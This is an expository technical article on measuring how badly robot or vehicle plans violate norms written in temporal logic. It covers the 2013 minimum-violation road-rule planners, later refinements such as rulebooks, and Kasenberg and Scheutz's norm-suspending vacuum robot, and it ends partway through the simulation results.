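# Measuring how badly a plan violates a norm over time

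## Norms as temporal-logic rules, and why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

A violation measure is a function that gives a number for how badly a course of behaviour breaks a rule. Engineers in robotics and automated driving want such numbers because a machine that works among people cannot always keep every rule it has. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give the example of a car that meets a parked vehicle in its lane. The car has to leave the lane briefly to get past, as a human driver would, because avoiding a collision matters more than lane-keeping. Most people would accept a few seconds over the line but not a kilometre on the wrong side of the road. To make that distinction, a planner (the program that picks the machine's route or actions) needs some way to compare the two.

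Norms are rules on behaviour over time, which may come from a law, an instruction or ordinary courtesy. Researchers in this field usually write them in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things unfold.

### Writing a norm as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". A plan produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the robot passes through, one per time step. Each state makes some propositions true and the rest false. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Gφ means that φ holds at every step from now on. Fφ means that φ holds at some step, now or later. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step, now or later, and φ holds at every step before it.

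An instruction such as "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" then becomes F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. They built a translator small enough to run on the robot itself. Operators can also nest. The rule "whenever the robot is at street 5, it must stay out of lot 2 until it reaches house 4" becomes G(street5 → (¬lot2 U house4)). Most users could not write that formula, and Schön and colleagues cite the expertise required as one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, along with scale. They count a translation as correct when it is satisfied by exactly the same sequences as the intended formula, so two formulas that look different can both be correct.

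A longer example shows how quickly ordinary demands pile up. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe an office robot that must keep returning to the kitchen, go to the meeting room straight after each kitchen visit, recharge again and again, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor:

GF kitchen ∧ G(kitchen → X room) ∧ GF recharge ∧ G wifi ∧ G ¬epoxy

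In LTL, GF means "always, at some later point", which expresses "again and again". One example compares two round trips through the office. The longer one satisfies the formula. The shorter one fails because the robot briefly leaves wifi range, and it would get the same verdict if the robot left for good.

Legal rules can be treated the same way. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the vehicle must then do. Exceptions go into the premise. "Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead" becomes G(follows → safe_distance). This step, which the paper calls codification, defines the rule's logical structure. But it doesn't specify details such as how many metres are safe at a given speed, which are set in a separate step, concretization.

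Moral and social norms fit too. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms, each with a weight for its importance:

| Norm | Formula, lightly simplified | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G rooms_clean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robot_damaged | 200 |
| Do not let a human come to harm | G ¬human_injured | 40,000 |
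| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G(¬robot_talks U ¬human_talking) | 5 |

In the last formula, U requires its second part to come true at some step, so a robot that waits silently beside a person who never stops talking still breaks the norm. A formula has an exact meaning, but that meaning may differ a little from what its writer intended.

The original form of LTL applies to infinite trajectories, but a delivery or a lane change ends. De Giacomo and Vardi describe a version for finite trajectories in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, where G means "at every step up to the last" and F means "at some step no later than the last". The syntax is the same, but some formulas change meaning. For example, GF kitchen on a finite trajectory requires only that the robot be in the kitchen at the last step, because F evaluated at the last step can only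 be satisfied at that step.

Other norms depend on a quantity. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for these in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators can carry time limits. In a later article, they give the example of a signal x that must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger rises, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In symbols this is G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger_rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1)). An STL formula is still either true or false of a signal, but the threshold also makes it possible to measure how far off the signal was. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, lists the ability to grade compliance as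 well as flag violations as an advantage of temporal logic. The usual grade, robustness, is a score based on the margin to the threshold.

### What an automaton does with a trajectory

To check a trajectory against an LTL formula, software first turns the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trajectory one step at a time and changes state according to which propositions hold. The automaton for G ¬epoxy needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact" and stays there as long as the robot keeps off the epoxy. The first step on the epoxy moves it to "broken", where it stays. The automaton accepts every trajectory that never leaves "intact".

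The automaton for F kitchen starts in "waiting", moves to "done" at the first visit to the kitchen and stays there. GF kitchen needs a different rule, because no single visit determines whether a trajectory satisfies it. A Büchi automaton, the standard kind for infinite trajectories, accepts when the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For GF kitchen, the automaton enters an accepting state on each kitchen visit and leaves it afterwards.

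*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) precisely defines the classes these examples fall into. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a trajectory that breaks the formula however it continues. A formula is a safety formula if every trajectory that breaks it has a bad prefix. G ¬epoxy is a safety formula because no continuation can satisfy it once a wheel has touched the epoxy, and a norm of this kind is a safety rule. A formula is co-safe if every trajectory that satisfies it has a good prefix, a finite beginning that satisfies the formula however it continues. "Eventually visit the kitchen" is a co-safe task. GF kitchen on infinite trajectories is neither a safety formula nor co-safe, because a robot can still start visiting the kitchen regularly after ignoring it for a thousand steps, or stop after a thousand visits.

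Once the automaton for a safety rule enters the "broken" state, its verdict is the same whether the robot leaves the epoxy at once or drives in circles on it for an hour.

### Searching for a plan that passes

An automaton checks an existing trajectory. To find a trajectory, a planner also needs a model of the world, which in the simplest case is a graph of places with an edge wherever the robot can move from one to another. The planner combines this graph with the automaton into a product, where each state pairs the robot's place with the automaton's state. The product has an edge from one pair to another when the robot can move from the first place to the second and that move takes the automaton from the first state to the second.

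Suppose the office has a charger, an epoxy strip and a kitchen, and the only way from the charger to the kitchen crosses the strip. The task is F kitchen ∧ G ¬epoxy, and its automaton has three states, "waiting", "done" and "broken", which gives nine pairs of location and state. From (charger, waiting), the robot can stay where it is or go to (epoxy, broken), and from there it can reach only (kitchen, broken) and (charger, broken). It can't reach any pair with "done", so no plan satisfies the formula. If there is also a corridor around the strip, the planner finds the path (charger, waiting), (corridor, waiting), (kitchen, done), after which the robot can stay in the kitchen forever.

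In general, the search looks for a lasso, a finite path that leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. Tůmová and colleagues note that a standard algorithm, nested depth-first search, finds one in time proportional to the size of the product. Most of the difficulty comes from the automaton, whose size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though they add that it is usually much smaller in practice. Co-safe tasks take less computation because the planner only has to find a path to an accepting state, without a cycle.

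Real robots slip, and their sensors make errors. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for this because each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, so a choice of actions gives a spread of possible trajectories instead of one. The planner therefore looks for a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) shows how to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The robot in the paper moves uncertainly and learns only on arrival whether a room contains, say, an item it is meant to collect.

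The method again builds a product, this time from the MDP and a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one response to each input. This one, a Rabin automaton, accepts a run if the run visits certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. The planner identifies the regions of the product where the robot can remain forever while meeting that condition. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of those regions, which a linear program computes. In the office example, if the robot skids from the corridor onto the epoxy one time in ten, the corridor route satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the route across the strip with probability 0, so the planner picks the corridor.

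### When no plan passes

If the corridor is blocked, no plan complies with the rules, and the usual kind of planner, as Tůmová and colleagues describe it, reports failure. That can be enough where someone has prepared a fallback. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model proposes a ranked list of driving actions, and a formal check removes those that could not comply with the safety requirements and formalised traffic rules. If no actions remain, the car carries out a fail-safe plan. A yes-or-no verdict is enough for this filtering, but it does not rank the actions it rejects.

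Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all of its norms at once. The task is then to find a "least bad" course of action. Because the definition depends on what the agent can do in its world, norms can conflict without contradicting each other logically, and even a single norm can produce a conflict. For example, the vacuum cleaner of Kasenberg and Scheutz cannot obey the norm G rooms_clean even when it is the only norm, because the person in the simulation keeps making messes and the robot has to stop to recharge.

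Other authors define conflict differently. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two obligations conflict when it is impossible to fulfil both. Kasenberg and Scheutz begin from that definition but object that, under standard principles, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) says two norms conflict when their contexts overlap and they evaluate the same or overlapping behaviour inconsistently, such as when one makes it obligatory and the other optional. A case in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) falls between these definitions. One norm tells a driver to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches, and another forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, so they conflict only when both vehicle and cyclist are present. In that paper, the agent minimises the weighted violations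 of its norms, which handles cases where one norm matters more than another but helps less when every option breaks the same norm.

Kasenberg's definition is useful for planning because it shows exactly where the probability-maximising method fails. Let Φ be the conjunction of all the norms. If the highest achievable probability of satisfying Φ is zero, then every policy satisfies Φ with probability zero, so every policy attains the maximum. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that the method of Ding and colleagues, on which they build, therefore cannot distinguish between policies when norms conflict. For example, it rates a robot that crosses the epoxy by the shortest line the same as one that parks on it.

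Maximising the probability of obeying every norm can also select a bad policy when that probability is small but not zero. Suppose one policy obeys every norm with probability 0.01 and otherwise collides with a person, while another never obeys them all but at worst passes a person 5 cm too close. Maximising the probability of full obedience selects the first policy, because it counts all failures the same, however much damage they cause.

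Tumova and colleagues distinguish the older problem of finding a behaviour that satisfies the formula from the newer one of finding the behaviour that satisfies it to the highest degree. The newer problem still makes sense when rules conflict and no behaviour satisfies them all, but someone has to decide what "degree" means.

### Four plans that tie

Personal space is a good test case because *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes it as the most widely modelled social norm in robot navigation. *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) writes it as a minimum distance from every person, with fallback levels for when the robot cannot keep that distance and still arrive safely and on time. At a minimum, the fallback guarantees no collision and a timely arrival, which a near miss satisfies as well as a polite pass does.

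Suppose a delivery robot must keep at least 1.0 m from people. If d is the distance to the nearest person, the norm is G(d ≥ 1.0 m). The robot moves for ten one-second steps, numbered 0 to 9, and only four plans are possible in the building. All four deliver at step 10, and there is only one norm, so neither the delivery nor the norm's weight distinguishes them. Each plan brings the robot too close to someone at some point. The shortfall is the number of metres by which d is then below 1.0.

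| Shortfall (m) at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plan D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In plan A the robot passes someone at 0.4 m, close enough to touch, and then keeps its distance for the rest of the trip. In plan B it spends five seconds at 0.9 m from a person, who might never notice. In plan C it stays at 0.7 m for the last three seconds before the handover. In plan D it comes within 0.8 m twice, with two seconds in between.

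The norm is a safety rule, so its automaton has two states, "intact" and "broken". It moves to "broken" at step 1 under plan A, at step 2 under plans B and D, and at step 7 under plan C, and then stays there. Plan D's second approach, at step 5, therefore does not change the verdict. All four plans violate the norm, so the probability of obeying it is zero under each, and a planner that maximises that probability has no basis for choosing among them.

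Designing a measure that breaks the tie means first choosing which moments count, such as every step below 1.0 m or only the worst one. The next choice is how much depth matters. A shortfall of 0.6 m could be six times as bad as one of 0.1 m, more than six times as bad, or equally bad. The method of combining the moments into one number then determines whether plan D's second approach adds to the first or has no effect on the result. Timing may also matter. Plan C's shortfalls come at the very end, and a measure could give them the same weight as shortfalls at the start or less.

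## Counting the moments that must be erased: the 2013 road-rule planners

In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, MIT's car used a crude timer to decide when to break the rule against driving in the left lane. Its software treated that lane as an obstacle. If the car made no progress for 15 seconds, the software deleted the obstacle so that the car could overtake. Chaudhari (2014), in *Algorithms for Autonomous Urban Navigation with Formal Specifications*, objects that many such conflicting rules and preset numbers make a system very hard to design and debug. The timer also determines only when the car may cross over, so it provides no basis for preferring two seconds in the left lane to two minutes.

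In 2013 researchers at MIT and their collaborators replaced the timer with a quantity to minimise, which they called the level of unsafety. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tumova, Hall and colleagues (2013) used discrete models of a robot to look for a route to the goal that violates only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest time. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) extended the method to vehicles that move continuously and tried it on a golf cart.

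### Erasing the bad moments

Suppose someone deletes steps from a trajectory, closes up the gaps, and checks whether the remainder obeys the rule. The level of unsafety is the size of the smallest deletion that works. Reyes Castro and colleagues write the trajectory as a word w = ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, where the letter ℓᵢ lists the propositions that are true at step i. If I is a set of step numbers, vanish(w, I) is the word without those steps. For a rule with automaton A and weight ϖ(A), the cost is

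λ(w, A) = min Σ_{i ∈ I} ϖ(A), over all sets I for which A accepts vanish(w, I).

Each erased step adds the rule's weight to the cost, so with a weight of 1 the cost is the number of erased steps. The empty word obeys every safety rule by convention, so even a trajectory that breaks the rule at every step has a finite cost, equal to its length when the weight is 1.

In continuous motion each letter also has a duration dᵢ, the time for which the same propositions stay true. Erasing it costs that time multiplied by the weight:

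λ(x, A) = min Σ_{i ∈ I} dᵢ · ϖ(A), over the same sets I.

The norm for the four delivery plans is G(d ≥ 1.0 m). Any step where d is below 1.0 m breaks this norm regardless of the other steps, so all such steps must be erased, and the rest of the plan then complies.

| Plan | Steps to erase | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2, 5 | 2 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |

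Plan A has the lowest cost even though it is the one in which the robot passes someone at 0.4 m, because "d ≥ 1.0 m" is as false at 0.4 m as it is at 0.9 m. Five seconds at a distance that a person might never notice have five times the cost of one second within touching range. Timing doesn't affect the cost either, unlike in the discounted variant that Kasenberg and Scheutz chose for their vacuum cleaner. Plan C would still have a cost of 3 if its bad steps came at the start of the trip.

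The steps in these plans last one second, so counting steps or seconds gives the same numbers. With half-second steps, the same four movements would require erasing 2, 4, 6 and 10 steps, but still 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds. The ranking stays the same as long as every plan uses the same step length. It can change when steps differ in length, which is normal for planners that link sampled positions by motions of whatever duration the vehicle needs. Five seconds on the wrong side of the road would then count as one step if the vehicle made a single motion, but as five steps if it made five one-second motions.

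Step length also affects trade-offs between rules. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step for driving on the wrong side and 10 for crossing the centre line. With one-second steps, a crossing carries the same penalty as ten seconds of wrong-side driving, but with steps of a tenth of a second, it carries the same penalty as only one second. Weighting by duration removes both problems.

### Finding the smallest deletion as a shortest path

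A trajectory of n steps has 2ⁿ sets of steps that could be erased, too many to try one by one. The planners instead add transitions to the rule's automaton that let it, in any state, ignore the current letter and stay where it is. Each added transition has a weight equal to the rule's weight, and the original transitions have weight zero. Ignoring a letter has the same effect as erasing that step, so the level of unsafety equals the smallest total weight of any run that ends in an accepting state.

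When the two-state automaton for personal space reads Plan B, the zero-weight transition at step 2 leads to "broken", so the automaton takes the transition of weight 1 that stays in "intact". It does the same at steps 3 to 6, so the run has a total weight of 5.

Reyes Castro and colleagues, and later Chaudhari, give a looser definition, in which the automaton can jump from any state to any other for a penalty. This does not match their own formula when the automaton has a "broken" state. Plan B could enter "broken" at step 2 and stay there without penalty, then jump back at step 9 for a penalty of 1, making the total 1 instead of 5. The error does not affect their experiments, where each rule needs only a one-state automaton, but it would matter to anyone implementing the method for more complicated rules.

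The planner then combines the automaton with its map of possible motions and multiplies each edge's penalty by its duration. A shortest-path search on this product returns the plan with the lowest total penalty. In the office where the only way to the kitchen crosses the epoxy strip, the search finds the quickest crossing, because stopping on the strip would add to the penalty.

The designer sorts multiple rules into priority classes, and each edge has one penalty per class. The planner adds up the penalties within each class and compares plans class by class, so a lower class matters only when all the higher ones tie. Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications*, describe a higher-priority rule as "infinitely more important" than a lower one. Reaching the goal is a fixed requirement outside the classes, and travel time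 breaks any remaining ties.

A car on a road has no ready-made graph of places, so Reyes Castro and colleagues build one. Their algorithm, MVRRT\*, adapts RRT\*, a standard motion-planning method. It picks a random position, finds the nearby positions from which the car could drive there, and connects the new position to whichever of them gives the best route. Then it checks whether any neighbour would have a better route through the new position. Reyes Castro and colleagues sketch a proof that the path converges, with probability one, to the best path as the number of samples grows.

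### Simulated streets and a golf cart

The simulated car moves at constant speed and has a limit on how sharply it can turn. It has to get from one corner of a small road network to another, subject to up to four rules.

| Rule | Priority class | Weight | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not drive on the sidewalk | 1 | 1 | time |
| Do not cross a solid centre line | 2 | 1 | number of crossings |
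| Do not drive in the wrong direction | 3 | 1 | time |
| Do not cross a dotted centre line | 3 | 10 | number of crossings |

With no rules, the planner found a route over the sidewalk with a travel time of 88.3. When Reyes Castro and colleagues added the sidewalk and direction rules, the car passed one obstacle, returned to the right lane, and crossed over again to pass a second. Travel time rose to 122.3, and the level of unsafety for driving in the wrong direction was 46.4.

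With the dotted-line rule added, the car stayed in the left lane past both obstacles instead of weaving. This path has a cost of 84.1, about 4 percent below the weaving path's 87.4, so a somewhat smaller weight on crossings would have brought the weaving back. The designers chose the weight of 10 to discourage frequent lane changes.

Another case shows how strict priorities can lengthen a trip. After 60 seconds of computing, the planner had a path with a level of unsafety of 28.3 in the third class and zero in the others. After 120 seconds, it had one with a level of only 1.6, from a slight breach of the direction rule during a turn, but the travel time was 215.8, more than twice that of the rule-free route. Because travel time only breaks ties, the planner accepts any detour that reduces the violation, however slightly.

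In the last case, with all four rules active, an early path crossed the solid line twice and scored (0, 2, 48.1) across the three classes. With more computing time, the planner found a path that crossed it once and scored (0, 1, 25.17).

The planner also ran on a Yamaha golf cart at the National University of Singapore. Laser range finders detected obstacles, and the lanes and sidewalks came from maps prepared in advance. The software kept adding samples until the best path's level of unsafety had nearly stopped changing, and it discarded parts of the graph that the cart could no longer reach. At about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned. The road curved to the right there, and since Singapore drives on the left, the best path without road rules would have cut through the oncoming lane. The run is good evidence that the method is fast enough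 for a slow vehicle, but it is weak evidence about reliability because Reyes Castro and colleagues don't report the number of trials or failures.

### Rules that link one moment to the next

When a norm can be checked at each moment separately, as personal space can, the total time that must be erased equals the total time spent in violation. Chaudhari therefore describes the level of unsafety as how long a trajectory violates the rule. That description fails when a rule connects different moments.

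The rule G(enter → X announce) requires a robot that enters a room to announce itself at the next step. If the robot enters at step 2 of a ten-step run, numbered from 0, and never announces itself, the announcement is overdue for 7 steps, or for 97 if the run lasts a hundred steps. The erasure cost is 1 in both cases, because deleting step 2 removes the entry and the rule then has nothing to apply to. The cost would still be 1 if the robot announced itself late, at step 6.

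That may be right if the rule exists to prevent one startling moment. If it exists so that people know a robot is in the room, the designer needs a different formula, such as G ¬(inside ∧ ¬announced), where "announced" stays true once the robot has spoken. Each step the robot spends inside before speaking is then a separate violation, and erasure counts every one.

Lane changes cause a different problem. Suppose the rule is never to change lanes, and a car spends 20 seconds in the right lane, 3 in the left and 20 in the right again. The least that must be erased is the 3 seconds in the left lane. If the car stays in the left lane for 60 seconds instead, the least that must be erased is the 40 seconds in the right lane. Both trips contain two lane changes, but the first is scored as a 3-second violation and the second as a 40-second one.

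Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, identified this problem with a smaller example. Their trajectory spends d₀ seconds in a state where p₀ holds and then d₁ seconds in one where it does not, and the rule is G(p₀ → X p₀). Erasure gives min(d₀, d₁), the shorter of the two periods, although only a single transition breaks the rule.

Their alternative applies to rules of the form "always P", where P may refer to the current state and the next one. The planner adds a penalty at each place in the trajectory where P fails. If the current state would break P whatever came next, the penalty is the time spent in that state. If only the move to the next state breaks P, the penalty is 1. For rules that refer only to the current state, this gives the same result as erasure, and for lane changes it counts the changes. The 2013 simulations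 had already penalized each crossing once regardless of duration, which departs from the formal definition. The later formula makes that exception a general rule.

Unlike erasure, the newer measure has the drawback of depending on how the rule is written. G ¬p and G(¬p ∧ X ¬p) allow the same trajectories if the last state is treated as repeating, as it is in this paper. Suppose a car spends 3 seconds in a forbidden state p, with permitted states before and after. Erasure gives 3 under both formulas. The newer measure gives 3 for the first and 4 for the second, because the second also adds 1 for the move into p.

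Wongpiromsarn and colleagues mainly wanted speed. Automata can get very large, and the running time of MVRRT\* grows with the square of the number of automaton states. Their planner has no automaton. It checks each pair of neighbouring states directly and adds the cost to the edge between them, so its running time has the same order of growth as that of ordinary motion planning. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the proof that the path converges to the optimum covers only rules without X.

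In simulation, the planner had to steer a car past a vehicle stopped in its lane. Its first priority was to avoid a collision and its second was to stay on the road. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the stopped vehicle were tied for third. After 40 rounds of 20 samples each, the planner had no violations in the first two classes, a violation score of 12.7 in the third, and a travel time of 37.0. A version that kept more connections between samples lowered the score to 11.9 and the travel time to 35.5. The planner keeps its graph from one round to the next and updates only the scores as the surroundings change, so as long as the graph contains a path to the goal, the car has a least bad option even when another vehicle does something unexpected.

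### Tasks left undone

Erasing steps from a trajectory cannot add a missing event. If the task is F kitchen (eventually visit the kitchen) and the robot never goes there, no selection of its steps contains a visit. The formula then takes a minimum over an empty collection of sets, so the violation has no finite value. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a robot that breaks down at the kitchen door from one that never left its charger.

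The conventions in the 2013 paper could produce a number for a plan that never reaches the kitchen, but not a useful one. If the empty word counted as fulfilling F kitchen, the robot could erase its whole trajectory, and the penalty would be the length of the trip, so a longer attempt would score worse than a shorter one. The penalized jumps between automaton states would add a penalty of one step for skipping the kitchen, regardless of how near the robot came.

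Reyes Castro and colleagues avoid the issue by applying the measure only to safety rules and assuming that the goal is reachable. Tůmová and colleagues instead handle unfinished tasks by giving a reward for each formula that a plan wholly satisfies. Under measures that let a planner replace events, the planner can insert the missing visit but receives a penalty.

Conditional tasks do have a finite erasure cost. If a robot under G(spill → F clean) spills something and never cleans it up, erasing the moment of the spill removes the violation. Only one step is erased, however long the mess stays on the floor.

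### Later planners

*Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility*, by Bharadwaj, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, applies the plain count of erased steps to small aircraft that carry people and cargo over cities. A controller for each region approves requests to land, take off or pass through. Every request has a timer that stands in for remaining fuel. The timer drops by one at each step and, once it reaches zero, stays there until the controller approves the request. The top-priority rule forbids any timer from reaching zero, and the rules in the class below it limit the number of aircraft in the region and at each landing site. Each step that a timer spends at zero must be erased, so the violation grows the longer approval is delayed, whereas under G(enter → X announce) it does not grow with the delay of a late announcement.

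*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also covers minimum-violation planning, in which each rule is written in finite-trajectory LTL and has a penalty. But time in violation suits some rules much better than others. A collision lasts an instant, and its duration is a poor measure of the damage. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) observes that the earlier temporal-logic planners measure every rule by time in violation, and instead uses rulebooks, a framework in which each rule has its own measure. The 2013 planners already ranked their rules, so compared with them, the separate measures are at least as important a change as ranking goals instead of blending them, which an article from Iowa State University presents as the main advance of rulebooks.

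In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 m ahead. Violations of the collision rule are measured by the square of the impact speed, which is 225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 if it brakes gently. The lane rule uses metres of deviation, and the traffic-flow rule uses lost speed. Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. With the probabilities in the example, the expected collision violation is 1.75 for gentle braking and 0.225 for keeping speed. Stopping hard or moving 1 m sideways reduces it to zero but violates lower-priority rules. The best choice depends on how much collision risk the designer accepts. These measures make planning harder, since existing rulebook algorithms require measures that add up along a trajectory, as durations do.

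Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object more generally that LTL planners depend on auxiliary violation measures that are "not inherent to the logic itself", which in their view severely limits the planners' usability. This is only partly fair to erasure. Its definition uses only whether shortened trajectories satisfy the rule, and two formulas that allow the same trajectories always give the same cost. But the weights and durations come from outside the logic, and nothing in LTL favours erasing moments over counting bad transitions. The objection is strongest where the depth of a violation matters, because once a trajectory records only whether "d ≥ 1.0 m" is true, no measure computed from that record can distinguish a pass at 0.4 m from one at 0.9 m.

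## Suspending norms at a price: the vacuum-cleaning robot of Kasenberg and Scheutz

The 2013 planners require the outcome of every move to be known in advance. This is impossible for a cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person, because the person may make a mess at any moment or walk into a room with broken glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea of erasing steps to Markov decision processes, where an action can have several possible outcomes, and to trajectories that never end. Their simulated vacuum cleaner has the four norms tabulated earlier, weighted 1 for keeping rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage, 40,000 for preventing injury and 5 for not interrupting.

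### Keeping or suspending a norm

At each step the robot takes an ordinary action, such as vacuuming or moving north, and chooses a "norm action" for each norm, either keep or suspend. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the automaton extended with these norm actions a conflict resolution automaton. Suspending a norm changes which steps count for that norm but has no effect on the room.

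The violation cost of a trajectory under one norm is

Viol = Σ γᵗ · Wₜ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Wₜ is the norm's weight if the robot suspends the norm at step t and 0 if it keeps it. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and it was 0.99 in all the experiments. The costs of several norms are added together. Suspending the cleaning norm for one step adds 1 to the total cost at step 0, about 0.90 at step 10 and about 0.37 at step 100. Kasenberg and Scheutz discount so that endless trajectories have finite costs, and they concede that discounting is debatable. A robot that suspends a norm of weight w forever from step 0 has a total cost of w/(1 − γ), which is 100w when γ is 0.99.

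Kasenberg restates the cost without mentioning automata, and in that form it is the erasure measure of 2013 with a discount added.

Reyes Castro and colleagues allow jumps to any automaton state for a penalty, so a robot could satisfy F kitchen without visiting the kitchen. In an endless setting with a discount, the discounted penalty would also shrink the longer the robot put off the jump. Freezing the state rules out these jumps, because the automaton then changes state only at steps that the robot keeps and reaches "done" only through a real visit.

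### Computing the policy

The planner builds a product MDP as Ding and colleagues do, but with a separate automaton for each norm. Each product action combines an ordinary action with a choice to keep or suspend each norm. An artificial state before step 0 lets the robot suspend a norm at the first step, an option it needs if the room is already dirty when it starts.

As in that method, the planner then looks for regions where the robot can stay forever with its norms satisfied, here apart from the suspended steps. Each region is an end component, which is a set of product states with some allowed actions in each. As long as the robot takes only those actions, it never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. The component is accepting if a robot that keeps visiting all its states meets the acceptance condition of the automata. The planner collects the accepting components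 that no larger component contains.

It then computes their costs by value iteration, a method that starts from a guess at each state's cost and repeatedly replaces the guess with the cost of the best action plus the discounted expected cost of what follows. One round finds the lowest-cost way to continue forever inside each component. A second round covers the whole product and finds the lowest-cost behavior from every other state, including the start. In this second round, states outside the components begin at the highest possible cost, the sum of all the weights divided by 1 − γ. For the four vacuum norms that is 40,206/0.01, or 4,020,600. States from which the robot can't reach any accepting component keep this maximum, so the planner avoids them.

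The behaviour that violates the norms least inside a component is not always an accepting one. Suppose the office robot must return to both its charger and the kitchen again and again, and the epoxy strip lies between them. Every crossing means suspending G ¬epoxy, so the robot minimises violation by never crossing, and then it fails to keep returning to one of the two places. Because of the discount, any plan that crosses has a larger discounted violation than one that crosses a little later, so no plan that meets the requirement is best.

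Kasenberg and Scheutz propose that the robot take a random action from the component with a small probability ε at each step, which guarantees that it visits every state again and again. In their tests, it was enough instead to restrict the robot to the lowest-cost actions and search for accepting components among what remained. In the epoxy example, no accepting component would remain, so the robot would have to rely on random actions to cross, and a smaller ε would mean longer waits between crossings.

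### Revising the record

The planner does all this once, before the robot moves. While the robot runs, it recomputes at every step which past steps it should have suspended.

Suppose the norm is G(enter → X announce), and the robot enters a room at step 2 but its loudspeaker fails at step 3. The robot kept the norm when it entered, so the automaton is in a state where an announcement is due. Unless the robot suspends the norm at step 3, the norm is permanently violated. Suspending it at step 3 leaves the announcement due at step 4, and if the loudspeaker stays broken, the robot has to suspend the norm at every later step. The penalty would then have been smaller if the robot had suspended the norm at step 2, because the entry would not have counted. The robot can choose that record in hindsight, which makes the penalty for the whole episode γ² times the norm's weight.

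To do this, the robot tracks every product state that is consistent with what has happened in the world under some sequence of norm actions. For each one it stores the cost C of the cheapest such sequence. At step t it adopts the product state s with the lowest value of

C(s) + γᵗ⁺¹ · Viol\*(s),

where Viol\*(s) is the expected future cost that value iteration has computed. It ignores states from which no accepting component is reachable. The stored costs can be updated from one step to the next, so the robot doesn't have to go back through its whole history.

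### Broken glass and a phone call

The simulation has two rooms, with the robot starting in Room 1 and the person in Room 2. At each step the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming uses 2 units of battery per step, and docking restores 3 per step. Once its battery is empty, the robot can do nothing more.

With the cleaning norm alone, the robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows, then docks and recharges. It has to suspend the norm at each step it spends docked while a room is dirty, but if its battery died, it would have to suspend the norm at every later step when a room was dirty.

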